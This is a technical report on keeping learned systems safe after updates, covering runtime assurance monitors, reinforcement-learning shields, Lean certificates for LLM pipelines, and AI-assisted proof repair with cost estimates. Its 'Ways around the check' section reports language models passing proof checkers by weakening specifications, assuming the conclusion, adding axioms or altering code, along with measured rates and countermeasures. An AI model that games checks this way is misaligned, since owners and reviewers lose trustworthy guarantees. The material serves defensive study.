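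The proof depends on its assumptions about the physical car being true. The table shows what happens with a stationary obstacle if one of those assumptions is wrong and the limiter still waits until its sensor reads 54.35 metres.

| Assumption | Actual condition | Reading at which it should have braked | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes give at least 5 m/s² | Wet road, 3 m/s² | 83.75 m | 13.3 m/s |
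| Delay is at most 0.5 s | 1 s | 69.4 m | 12.3 m/s |
| Distance reading is exact | Reads 5 m too long | 59.35 m | 7.1 m/s |

The delay must include the time between one check and the next. The rule for a moving car also assumes that the car ahead stops by braking. If the car ahead hits a parked lorry, it stops almost at once, and most of the 25-metre allowance disappears.

*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally proves the safe-distance rule for cars travelling in the same direction and for cars approaching each other. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) leaves quantities such as the obstacles' top speed and the sensors' error as symbols in its proof, so an engineer who fits a less accurate sensor can substitute the new error value without redoing the proof.

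### Runtime assurance

Engineers call this approach runtime assurance. Its best-known form is the Simplex architecture. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes it as an untrusted high-performance controller, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them. In the example, the network is the untrusted controller, full braking is the safe controller, and the monitor compares D with the gap. Engineers first developed Simplex to test new controllers on safety-critical systems and to replace controllers while a system was running, so it was designed to handle updates from the start.

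The monitor has to switch to the safe controller while that controller can still recover the system. Nesti and colleagues applied the architecture to a motor-balanced pendulum and calculated a set of positions and speeds from which the safe controller is certain to recover it. For a small rover, where equations covering every danger are hard to write, they suggest limits on speed and on distance from obstacles. They also isolated the network from the safety functions on the same chip, so that a network crash or late output couldn't stop the monitor. The software that isolates them becomes part of the trusted base.

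The most demanding test so far used a modified F-16 fighter jet. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that repeatedly predicts what would happen if the aircraft began a backup manoeuvre, such as returning to level flight. The system leaves the pilot's commands unchanged when the aircraft is far from any limit, blends in more of the manoeuvre as the aircraft nears one, and takes over completely at the edge. In 14 scenarios over five flights, the aircraft stayed within its limits on altitude, position and g-force, even when the pilot deliberately tried to break them. A human was flying, so the flights don't show how much overrides would reduce a learned controller's performance.

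*Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control* (2026) gives figures for that loss. An automatic assistant helped a pilot follow a target, and the researchers introduced four kinds of fault. Without a safety filter, the faults made the tracking error 8% to 77% larger than the pilot's unaided error. With the filter, the error stayed within 14% of the unaided error, and under the worst fault it was 13% smaller. But the filter was active between 67% and 100% of the time. An owner who saw such figures after an update would still have a safe system, but would have good reason to reject the new model.

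The backup controller usually needs its own proof, but some designs avoid this. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes designs that compute a safe trajectory during operation and keep the latest one as a fallback. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, prove that runtime checks can replace the proof of the backup. In one case study, neural networks provably prevented collisions within groups of F-16s, even though the networks occasionally gave unsafe commands. With this design, engineers could retrain both controllers without a new proof. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, also retrain the main network during operation and return control to it after an override.

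### Shields for reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a version of this component is called a shield. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes two places to put one. A shield before the learner limits it to safe actions, while a shield after the learner replaces the action it chose only if that action is unsafe. For example, if a policy would choose among three actions with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a shield before the learner removes the first, the policy chooses between the other two with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4.

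*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a tool that computes a shield once, before training, from an automatically generated model of a grid world. On a slippery floor beside lava, for example, the tool calculates the lowest probability of ever touching the lava that the agent can achieve. Engineers can use the same shield for every policy they later train in that world, but they have to compute a new one if the lava moves.

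In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) found that a shield could speed up learning and improve the agent's final performance. Their agents also stayed safe after initial training with a shield, so the team could switch off a shield that was too cautious. Switching it off loses the advantage for re-verification, though, because the evidence of safety then applies to only one set of weights. A shield with errors can also block the best safe action, according to *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022).

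Overrides don't always make a system safer. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026) tested a filter that works like a shield placed after the learner, on drones that had learned to keep apart while their satellite navigation was unreliable. On its most cautious setting, the filter replaced up to 100% of the policy's actions. At every setting, the rate of near collisions was statistically no different from that in nominal operation. The filter could nearly always find an action that satisfied its rule, so a lack of safe options doesn't explain the result. The filter either didn't intervene or disrupted what the drones had learned without any benefit.

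### Certificates for language-model pipelines

A fixed checker can also surround a language model. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) describes a method that takes the model's output as given and certifies only the structured computation that follows. The proof assistant Lean checks each certificate, and an auditor needs neither the model's weights nor its prompts. The proofs therefore remain valid when the model is replaced.

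For an agent that manages files, people write conditions such as "the path is inside the permitted folder" or "no more than five deletions", and the checker blocks any action that breaks one. Koomullil inserted 18 unsafe actions into an agent's runs. The checker blocked 12 of them, compared with 5 for a list of forbidden patterns. The checker also blocked none of six destructive actions that the tasks allowed. Of the six unsafe actions it missed, five were deletions within the limit of five, and the other moved a recently changed file in a task with no rule about the age of moved files. The proofs were correct in all six cases, but the rules didn't forbid those actions.

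Another type of certificate covers answers based on retrieved documents. A language model splits the answer into claims, and another model scores how strongly the documents support or contradict each one. The checker then confirms that enough of the answer has support and that the contradicted share is below a limit. In the final test, this method blocked all 264 answers with a planted contradiction and wrongly blocked 6.4% of 203 unaltered ones. Requiring support for 90% of an answer instead of 50% raised the wrongly blocked share to 22.7%.

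These results need some caution, because an earlier version failed most of its preregistered hypotheses, and Koomullil then revised both the method and the hypotheses. A simpler check that looked only for contradictions caught 97.7% of the altered answers and wrongly blocked 4.4% of the others. This suggests most of the performance comes from the model that scores the claims. Lean can confirm the arithmetic on those scores but not that the scores are right. Koomullil recommends re-evaluating the scoring model every month and whenever someone replaces it or the document collection.

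Checking a certificate usually takes less than a tenth of a second. Producing one can take much more computation. Koomullil estimates that the heaviest configurations would multiply the computation per answer by 5 to 20, though checks on an agent's actions add almost nothing. The owner has to run this extra computation for every answer, whether or not the model has changed. The method is therefore worthwhile for a frequently updated model that answers a few high-stakes questions, but not for a popular chatbot that changes twice a year.

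### Checking actions against a model of the world

The speed limiter works because its rule depends on only four numbers about the car. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose extending the idea to much more general AI systems. A world model would predict the effects of an action, a specification would define which effects are acceptable, and a verifier would have to approve each output before it could affect anything. Developers have to repeat a thorough set of tests for each new AI system. The researchers expect that once developers have good specifications and scalable verification methods, they could check later systems against the same specifications at a much lower marginal cost.

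Any such guarantee is relative to the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues show how errors in it accumulate. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that it proves safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε at 1 in 10,000, this is 90% for 1,000 steps but 37% for 10,000. The authors suggest monitoring for signs that the world model is wrong, with a trustworthy backup system ready to take over. They also suggest deploying a system for a limited period, then shutting it down or moving it to a safe mode unless it passes verification again. This would strengthen the guarantee but require re-verifying systems that hadn't changed.

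Critics doubt that anyone can build the world model. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk given in a personal capacity, Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues that the proposal only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality. Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* makes a similar case using one of the proposal's own examples, a system that screens DNA sequences for harmful uses. Dickson argues that predicting what a new virus would do to a person would require simulating a human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Dickson adds that a customer has no easy way to confirm that a proof describes the machine in use.

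A commenter on the essay replied that the DNA proposal was narrower than this, citing its example of a synthesiser that provably cannot make certain listed pathogens. Dalrymple and colleagues had already answered the general objection by arguing that the world model can include its own uncertainty, and that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, which a model at least makes explicit. The second argument is fair, but explicit assumptions can still be wrong. The disagreement matters less for a list of forbidden sequences, which a machine can compare with each order, than for "harm to human health", which nobody can yet calculate from a sequence.

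*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) also describes such world models as hard to build. Learning them from data would save human work, but then the world model would change too. If a new version predicts different effects, an action approved under the old one may no longer be acceptable. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes refining the model and its verification together as agents gain experience, but this is more a research vision than a tested method.

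Dalrymple led a British government programme, Safeguarded AI, that set out to build such a system. Its original aims included building a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only behind verified "gatekeepers". In May 2026 the programme's new director, Ammann, wrote in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement on this had become less likely. The programme has moved £18 million from training specialised AI models to tools for mathematical modelling and proof, and is starting with cybersecurity. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview published by ARIA, the agency that funds the programme, Dalrymple explains that general AI models were improving so quickly that specialised ones seemed less worthwhile. His leading candidate for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall. A firewall can inspect all the traffic it has to allow or block, so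 it needs a much simpler model of the world than a system that screens DNA.

### What still needs checking after an update

A fixed component makes re-verification unnecessary only for changes that its proof doesn't depend on. For the speed limiter, these would be the consequences of some common updates:

| Update | What the owner has to check again |
|---|---|
| Retrained driving network | How well it drives and how often the limiter overrides it |
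| Retrained camera network that measures the gap | The limit on its error |
| New tyres or a heavier load | The braking figure |
| New computer or slower software | The delay |
| New task, such as driving in reverse | The rule and its proof |

The camera network is the hardest case. If it fails to detect a pedestrian, the limiter calculates correctly for an empty road and can't protect the pedestrian. After each retraining, the owner needs new statistical evidence of how rarely this happens. Engineers can avoid some of this testing by giving the limiter its own radar that isn't retrained. They can also have the monitor check the assumptions on which the learned controller's safety depends. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes a layer that lets the controller act freely only while those assumptions hold, so a car that detected a wet road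 could switch to a lower braking figure.

The rule also covers only the dangers written into it. If the limiter brakes hard to avoid a lorry, the vehicle behind may hit the car. A driving network that triggers the limiter every few seconds is unfit for use, even though it meets the specification.

The design works only if the component can check an action before it takes effect, using quantities it can measure, and has a safe alternative to substitute. Speed, altitude, file locations and spending all suit such checks. Engineers don't have to define everything the model does to write the rule. As Dalrymple and colleagues note, they can specify that a car must not collide even though they can't specify what it means to recognise every object correctly.

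A fixed check is harder to write for harmful advice from a chatbot. Refusing to answer is often safe, but whether advice is harmful can depend on who follows it and in what circumstances, and people disagree about borderline cases. A list of forbidden words is easy to check but also easy to get around. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that such substitutes for harm can stop tracking it once a capable system optimises against them. The owner can use a learned classifier to judge the answers instead, but that brings back the repeated statistical testing that a fixed check avoids.

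## How AI repairs the proofs of changed software

Engineers sometimes have to edit a speed limiter or firewall that has a proof. If an edit breaks the proof, someone has to change the proof until it checks again, which is called proof repair. On seL4, experts did this by hand, and one change to the rules about access rights took about a person-year. Language models can now make some repairs in about an hour, for less than $50 of computation.

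### The repair loop

A repair loop begins when a programmer changes some code and the build system reports that a proof no longer passes the checker. A control program sends a language model the broken proof, the error message and some of the surrounding code. The model proposes a new proof, and the control program runs the checker on it. If the check fails, the model gets the new error message and tries again, until a proof passes or the attempts run out.

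The model may need very little information to repair a proof. *Fix, Not Just Resample* (2026) describes a prompt that contains the statement still to be proved, the failed step and the error message from the proof assistant Lean. In one example, the failed step was meant to reorder a sum, and the model replaced that step with the rule that n + 0 = n.

The model's mistakes don't weaken the guarantee, because proof assistants such as Isabelle and Lean check every step with a small piece of code called the kernel, which accepts only valid inferences. The kernel rejects a wrong proof however convincing it looks, so a mistake wastes only computation.

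A model can repair failed proofs more reliably when it sees the error message and can retry. In *CAPRI*, Woodcock, Leite and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.6 twelve failed Isabelle proofs and ran each version of their loop three times per proof. The model made 22 valid repairs in 36 runs with one attempt and no error message, and 31 in 36 with the error message and up to four attempts. Most of the gain came from proofs that the model could already repair in some runs. The number of proofs repaired at least once rose only from ten to eleven.

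When the model runs out of attempts without finding a proof, the owner doesn't know why. The model may have missed a proof that exists, or the programmer's edit may have introduced a bug, in which case no proof exists. To find out which, someone has to look for a counterexample or read the code.

### Ways around the check

A proof assistant can confirm that a set of files contains valid proofs, but not that the files still state what the developer wanted to prove. A model allowed to edit every file can therefore pass the check by changing what the files state instead of repairing the proof.

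| What the model does | Why the check passes | How to catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Weakens the specification, for example to "true" | The weaker statement is provable | Compare everything outside the proof with the original |
| Adds the conclusion as an assumption | The conclusion follows at once | Compare everything outside the proof with the original |
| Adds an axiom, or a command that skips a proof | The checker takes these on trust | List every axiom the finished proof depends on |
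| Changes the program | The new program does meet the specification | Remove the proof hints and compare the code with the programmer's version |

Woodcock and colleagues tested five versions of the loop in 180 runs, and Isabelle accepted the final result in 144 of them. In six of those 144, the model had changed text outside the proof it was supposed to repair. It added the conclusion as an assumption in one run and deleted protected text near the proof in the other five.

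The team caught these cases with a contract, a file that marks which lines the model may edit. A separate program compares the old and new files and rejects any difference outside those lines, even a harmless space. Another version of the loop lets the model return only the body of the proof, so it can't alter the theorem. That version made 29 valid repairs in 36 runs with no violations. It used 13% more tokens (the fragments of text that providers charge for) than the version that could edit the whole file, which made 31 repairs.

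Restricting the edits a model can make can lower the cost of proof repair. In *BlueprintRepair* (Khrulev, 2026), a model repairs Lean proofs through ten permitted operations, none of which can change the target theorem. Per solved problem, free-form patches cost 1.30 times as much as this method, and complete rewrites cost 2.06 times as much.

Models can also change the program by accident. Tools for Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, often have a model write out the whole program again with proof hints added, and the model sometimes makes other changes, such as giving a variable a different starting value. *DafnyPro* (2026) describes a check that removes the hints and confirms that the remaining code is identical to the original.

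Small changes can build up over a long project. *Contract-Aware Rescue of a Drifted Isabelle Development* (2026) describes a project whose developers started with nine files of definitions and theorem statements and used ChatGPT to look for proofs. Isabelle accepted the result, but a later comparison with the original outline showed that definitions, assumptions and public claims had changed.

In Woodcock and colleagues' tests, 4.2% of accepted results had changed protected text. At that rate, if nobody compared the files, the chance of at least one such change in 50 accepted repairs would be

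1 − 0.958⁵⁰ ≈ 88%

Twelve proofs are too few to estimate the rate elsewhere. But comparing files takes almost no computation, so there is little reason to skip it.

### How often refactoring breaks a proof

Programmers often refactor code, reorganising it without changing what it does. Mandiga and Li (2026), in *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?*, measured how often this breaks a proof. Their benchmark, RefactorProof, starts from 185 small Lean programs from the VERINA collection. Five kinds of automatic edit produced 458 variants, and Lean proved that each gives the same output as the original for every input. Mandiga and Li then ran the old proof on the new code without changing the proof or the specification.

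The researchers tested reference proofs that VERINA's developers wrote for 46 of the programs, and proofs from three language models that specialise in Lean. The table shows the average percentage of variants on which the old proof still worked.

| Edit | Variants | Reference proofs | DeepSeek, 7B | Goedel, 8B | Goedel, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give the result a temporary name before returning it | 180 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
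| Move the whole body into a helper function | 178 | 2.2 | 10.0 | 25.0 | 24.0 |
| Move one branch into a helper function | 18 | 18.2 | 22.2 | 20.0 | 25.0 |
| Swap two terms, such as a + b to b + a | 50 | 18.2 | 54.5 | 60.6 | 57.6 |
| Reverse a condition and swap its branches | 32 | 66.7 | 100 | 90.0 | 87.5 |

The two edits that create helper functions change the program's structure. Across both, 4.3% of the reference proofs survived, compared with 13.3% to 26.8% of the specialised models' proofs.

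One reference proof that failed was about a function that returns the last digit of a number. Nearly all the reference proofs begin by replacing the function's name with its definition and then simplify the result. After the edit, the definition is only a call to the helper, so Lean has nothing to simplify and the proof stops.

Some of the models' proofs began by stating that the function equals its original body, which Lean can confirm by working through the definitions. Proofs with this step still worked after structural edits in all six tasks where they appeared, while other proofs still worked in 6 of 31. But the step also makes the proof depend on the exact wording of the original code. When an edit swapped terms or reversed a condition, proofs with this step failed in all three tasks tested, while proofs that relied on automatic simplification still worked in 17 of 19.

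A broken proof may still be easy to repair. Without using a language model, Mandiga and Li wrote a simple automatic edit that adds the helper's name to the list of definitions the proof expands. Where this edit was possible, it repaired 51 of 54 broken reference proofs and 58 of 85 broken proofs from the specialised models. It typically changed two words or symbols on one line.

How often proofs break is therefore a poor guide to what maintaining them costs:

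repair cost of an update = number of broken proofs × average cost of repairing one

Renaming a function might break 960 out of 1,000 proofs, but one search-and-replace could fix them all. Changing an important invariant might break only 20, each of which takes days to repair. *Growing Mathlib* (2025) explains that a Lean library can mark an old name as deprecated, which gives dependent projects time to switch. This doesn't help when a file is renamed, because Lean looks for the file before it handles deprecated names.

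Luck also affects which proofs survive. When a specialised model had produced several valid proofs of the same program, at least one edit broke some of those proofs but not others for 54% to 71% of programs, depending on the model. An owner could keep several proofs of each program and try them all before attempting a repair.

Mandiga and Li could compare each specialised model's proofs with reference proofs on only 21 to 25 programs, which were typically one line long and never recursive. On these programs, the models' proofs had survival rates 16 to 20 percentage points higher than the reference proofs. But each model proved at most 16% of the full collection in five attempts per program. The edits also didn't change algorithms or data structures, so the results don't cover the kinds of change that took the most work on seL4.

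### From learned patches to language models

Researchers automated some proof repair before language models could write proofs. PUMPKIN PATCH, from 2018, derived patches from related changes to specifications and proofs in the proof assistant Rocq, then called Coq. PUMPKIN Pi, from 2021, carried proofs over when a programmer replaced one data type with an equivalent one. Baldur, from 2023, used a language model to write whole Isabelle proofs and repair them from error messages. Sisyphus compared the old and new versions of an OCaml program and repaired most of the proof, but a person had to fill in some key parts.

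Much of the recent work trains or tests models on proofs that no software update has broken. For *Learning to Repair Lean Proofs from Compiler Feedback* (2026), Wang, Chess and colleagues made 260,000 faulty Lean proofs by introducing errors into correct ones, for example by replacing a theorem with a similar one that doesn't fit. After training on these, a 4-billion-parameter model fixed 27.4% of the test proofs in one attempt, up from 1.1%. *ProofCoder* (2026) presents an agent that writes Rocq proofs about software from scratch.

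These skills are also useful after an update, because a model that can write a new proof doesn't need the old one. But success at writing first drafts or repairing deliberately damaged proofs may not carry over to proofs that have failed in real projects. Woodcock and colleagues took half their tasks from projects' histories, though it isn't clear that all of those proofs had ever worked, and created the other half by deleting working proofs. The three versions of the loop that allowed four attempts succeeded in all 54 runs with deleted proofs, but in only 38 of 54 with historical failures. Across all 180 runs, each valid repair took about 14,000 tokens.

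### Repairing a verified compiler

*Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent* (Rinard, 2026) gives costs for repairs that followed real code changes. Its system, ACDC, tests and repairs Axon, a verified compiler that a coding agent wrote in Lean under a developer's supervision.

A compiler translates programs into machine instructions and often rewrites them to run faster. Nobody has proved that Axon's rewrites are correct for every program, so each rewrite comes with a certificate for the specific program it changes. A checker tests 31 conditions and discards the rewrite if any fails. A proof shows that the checker never accepts a rewrite that changes what the program does.

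ACDC generates random programs and collects the certificates that the checker rejects. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 then looks for the cause. Sometimes the rewrite or its certificate is wrong. In other cases, the checker is too strict, so the agent has to loosen it and repair the checker's proof.

The agents made 23 repairs and dealt with every fault the tests found. Nine repairs required changes to proofs, eight for the checker and one for Axon's description of the processor. Each of the nine took 35 to 79 minutes. Not counting earlier failed attempts, they cost $124 in total at published prices, or $6.71 to $43.54 each. The table shows five of them.

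| Change | Code lines added / removed | Proof lines added / removed | Minutes | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplify both sides of a comparison between integers | 4 / 3 | 3 / 1 | 46 | $8.73 |
| Compare final values only at endings the program can reach | 2 / 0 | 28 / 22 | 45 | $7.29 |
| Correct how the processor compares floating-point numbers | 21 / 5 | 24 / 24 | 36 | $6.71 |
| Ignore branches that the program never takes | 29 / 11 | 133 / 53 | 70 | $17.65 |
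| Skip unreachable parts of the program | 31 / 0 | 196 / 63 | 79 | $43.54 |

The last change took the most work because the checker now works out which parts of a program can run, and the agent had to prove that the checker never skips one. Even the first change took 46 minutes, although it altered only four lines of proof, because the agent also had to reproduce the fault, find its cause and test the repair.

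In the main series of tests, the seven repairs to the checker cost $15.71 on average. The six repairs to the rewrites and their certificates needed no proof work and cost $5.21 on average. The two groups of repairs dealt with different faults, so proof work may not explain the whole gap.

Axon's correctness theorem holds even for a compiler that never speeds up a program, so an agent can prevent a rejection by switching off the rewrite that caused it. In two repairs, the agent did this for awkward cases instead of extending the code that writes certificates. Rinard regards these as engineering decisions. One of them lost no optimization, because the checker had already been discarding the rewrite.

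Rinard read the code for every repair and found no evidence that the agent had tailored any of them to the tests. The final series of 3,758 random programs, generated by a new method, produced no rejections. But Axon compiles a small language, and an older or larger compiler might be harder to repair.

### Upgrades to proof tools

Updates to proof assistants and their libraries can also break proofs, even when the program hasn't changed. *Lean Pool* (Ilin, 2026) describes an archive of 211 mathematics projects that AI agents keep compatible with new versions of Lean and its main library, Mathlib. Across six upgrades, the number of projects that failed to compile ranged from 3 of 148 to 100 of 143.

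The most recent of these upgrades broke 97 of 191 projects. The agents' repair jobs were marked successful for 95 of them, but the combined archive still had errors, which agents then had to fix. In all, the upgrade changed 639 files and about 6,000 lines, including some cleanup. Ilin had no records of the cost or the human labour.

The archive then passed its checks, but some supporting theorems had gained stronger assumptions, so they now apply in fewer cases. That may be a reasonable response to a change in the library, but a successful build doesn't show whether users still have the theorem they need. *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized* (2026) makes a similar point about definitions. Even after experts have reviewed one version of a library, someone has to check that the definitions in later versions still mean the same thing.

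Verus, which verifies Rust programs, has the same problem. *ExVerus* (2026) reports that some proofs accepted by the August 2024 version fail in the July 2025 version, which has stricter requirements. The upgrade also affected an AI system that writes Verus proofs, because its prompts explained how to respond to the old version's error messages. Owners may therefore have to maintain the repair tool as well as the proofs.

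### Changes that remain hard

The hardest repairs need a new explanation of why the program works. Suppose a function finds the largest number in a list by checking each number in turn. Its proof uses the invariant that the variable `max` holds the largest number seen so far. If a programmer changes the function to search both halves of the list at once, the proof needs an invariant for each half and a step that combines the results. The error message may show that the old argument fails without showing how to construct the new one.

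Xie and Wang (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason Like Automated Theorem Provers for Rust Verification?*, tested a related skill by removing steps from Verus proofs and asking ten language models to fill the gaps. The models often succeeded when most of the surrounding proof remained, but did much worse as more of it was removed. They had particular trouble with the intermediate steps that track how a program's variables change. A new invariant needs many such steps, and in a large system like seL4 it has to hold for every operation. Agents could work on the operations in parallel, but only once they had an invariant that worked for every operation.

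When a programmer changes a data structure, PUMPKIN Pi's approach to proof repair works if the old and new types hold equivalent information. But replacing a list with a set discards the order of the items. Any proof that relied on the order then needs a different argument, and the program may no longer do what its users expect.

Proof repair is even harder to automate when the specification changes, because the AI has no fixed target. *Event-B Agent* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that can revise a formal model of a program and its proofs together. On 27 new systems, it proved 97.9% of the statements needed to show that each model was consistent and met its formal requirements. Someone still has to compare those requirements with what people asked for.

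Tests can help check a specification against what it describes, as the repair to Axon's floating-point comparisons shows. Axon's description of the processor compared floating-point numbers as if they were integers, which puts negative numbers in the wrong order. To correct this, the agent had to restate an axiom, which Lean accepts without proof. Lean couldn't check whether the new axiom matched the real processor, so ACDC ran 4,600 random instruction sequences on both the description and the processor, and the results agreed every time. Few specifications describe something that engineers can test so directly.

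## What checking every change would cost

Language models can now write very large proofs as well as repair small ones. AI agents finished three very large proofs in September and October 2026, and the published details help estimate what an owner would pay to re-verify a program after every update.

### Three large proofs

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the project closest to everyday software. Working with the verification company Theorem, Anthropic had Claude prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries, and Claude found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. Each test has an entry point, a small program that passes the input to the library. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic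 Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 entry points and all inputs under 64 megabytes. They show that the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion, on a modelled RISC-V processor running Linux. Based on the total in Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026), the proofs average about 1.5 million lines per library, seven times the length of the original seL4 proof.

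The second project formalised a mathematical proof, which means rewriting it so that a proof assistant can check every step. Fermat's Last Theorem is the statement that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is more than 2. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that dozens of Claude agents formalised the theorem's proof in 11 days, in 13 million lines of Lean. One researcher gave occasional high-level instructions, such as which theorem to finish soon. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* described an earlier version of Claude Code that could complete many proof steps but needed an expert to manage the project.

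The agents failed at first because they lost track of the project's state, but succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that records which theorems depend on which. They used about six billion output tokens in all. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* gives the price of a comparable model, Claude Fable 5.1, as $50 per million output tokens. At that price the run would cost about $300,000, or about $10 for each of the 29,500 theorems in the final proof, excluding input tokens and salaries. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard had received £1 million to work on the same formalisation for five years.

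People did more of the work in the third project. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents for 24 days to formalise the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. The original proof runs to about 15,000 pages. The formal version has 43.1 million lines of Lean and departs from the published arguments in 34 noteworthy places where the team had to resolve a problem. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, lists 31 contributors.

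Smaller projects no longer need a company's budget. In three days, Anthropic researchers used three personal Claude subscriptions to formalise a well-known theorem about sums of three primes.

### From a finished proof to a maintained one

These projects give a rough upper limit on the cost of repair. If agents can write a proof from scratch for a known price, an owner whose old proof can't be repaired can get a new one for about the same price. The projects provide much less evidence about how often an update would break a proof, or how much of the proof it would break.

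The two mathematical theorems also have an advantage over software because their statements don't change. Lean's main library already had a statement of Fermat's Last Theorem, and a program confirmed that Claude had proved exactly that statement. A company's billing software has no agreed statement of what it should do to check it against, and next year's version may have to do something different.

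The library proofs are more like ordinary software in this respect, but they apply to compiled code. A new compiler, or a different setting on the old one, can produce different machine instructions from the same source, and the owner would then have to re-verify the library.

Very long proofs can also be expensive to maintain. The classification has 2.05 million declarations, Lean's term for definitions and theorems. If an upgrade to Lean broke 1% of them and each needed a separate $20 repair, the repairs would cost $410,000. That is closer to a worst case, because one search-and-replace might fix most of them, as it does after a renaming. Prove2Me limits the breakage by storing each theorem's statement and proof in separate files, so the statements work like the stable interfaces of verified software.

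Sometimes the checker itself needs an update. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug in every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1. The security firm used it to make Lean display a very short "proof" of the theorem as checked. Once the developers fix such a bug, owners have to rerun all their proofs on the new version. Proofs that don't exploit the bug should still pass, so rerunning them mostly takes machine time.

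### A worked budget

Suppose a company makes 10,000 updates a year to verified software. Each costs $1 to check, 5% break a proof that an AI system repairs for $20, and 2% alter the specification, which an expert then reviews for $300. These figures are illustrative. The annual cost is

10,000 × ($1 + 0.05 × $20 + 0.02 × $300) = $10,000 + $10,000 + $60,000 = $80,000

That is $8 per update, three quarters of which pays people to read specifications. The next table varies one assumption at a time.

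| Assumption changed | Checking | Repair | Review | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10,000 | $10,000 | $60,000 | $80,000 |
| Each check costs $10 | $100,000 | $10,000 | $60,000 | $170,000 |
| 30% of updates break a proof, and a repair costs $40 | $10,000 | $120,000 | $60,000 | $190,000 |
| One repair in ten fails, and an expert finishes it in two days at $800 a day | $10,000 | $90,000 | $60,000 | $160,000 |
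| Only 0.1% of updates alter the specification | $10,000 | $10,000 | $3,000 | $23,000 |
| Three times as many updates | $30,000 | $30,000 | $180,000 | $240,000 |

If the other figures stay the same, checking costs more than review when each check costs more than $6. Repairs cost more than review when the average repair costs more than $120, or when more than 30% of updates need a $20 repair.

A dollar per check is a high estimate for a small library. The s2n proofs reran in about ten minutes, which would cost about 17 cents on a machine rented for $1 an hour. A proof with millions of lines could take far longer, unless the build system rechecks only the parts that depend on the edited code.

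$20 is a reasonable average cost for a repair when the work goes well. Rinard's nine proof repairs on a verified compiler averaged about $14. Woodcock and colleagues' repairs were much smaller and took 14,000 tokens each, which would cost at most 70 cents at Fable 5.1's output price.

A few very expensive repairs could raise the average, though. The developer of the Fiducia programming language spent about $3,000 and four days having Claude work on one hard Rocq proof. After more than 3,000 rounds of compiling and fixing, five lemmas remained unproved. If one repair in a hundred cost that much, the average would rise from $20 to about $50. The owner would also still need an expert, as in the fourth row of the table. About one run in seven failed in Woodcock and colleagues' tests, even with error messages and four attempts, so one failure in ten isn't a pessimistic guess.

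The least certain figure is the $300 for review, which would buy three hours at $100 an hour. A reviewer may settle a new file-size limit in minutes, but reviewing a new rule about who may see a patient's records could take weeks and involve lawyers.

How often review is necessary depends on the kind of specification. "The program never crashes" means the same thing after every update, so an owner who wanted only the guarantee that Claude proved for the 123 libraries would be near the fifth row of the table. Claude also didn't have to invent entry points, because OSS-Fuzz already had them. But a library that returns the wrong answer without crashing still satisfies this specification. An owner who wants a guarantee about the answers has to describe the correct answers and revise that description when they change.

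### The case for verifying everything

Kleppmann expects AI to make formal verification mainstream for economic reasons. A proof is worth writing when it costs less than the bugs it would prevent, which is rarely the case at half a person-day per line of code, as with seL4. Developers also have less reason to pay for prevention because users bear much of the cost of bugs. If AI makes proofs far cheaper, they will be worth writing for much more software. Kleppmann adds that AI-written code increases the need for proofs, because they would let people trust the code without reading it.

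The saving on code review can exceed the whole budget. If a programmer would otherwise spend half an hour reading each update, at $100 an hour, code review costs $500,000 a year. A proof system that cost $80,000 and made this reading unnecessary would save about six times its cost. The saving is smaller if programmers still have to read the code for faults the specification doesn't cover, such as slowness or a confusing screen.

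Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, makes a similar case in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?*. Companies often spend more time testing and qualifying a product than programming it, so de Moura argues that making proofs easier to produce would speed up development. Proofs would also catch faults that tests miss, such as encryption code whose running time reveals part of the secret key.

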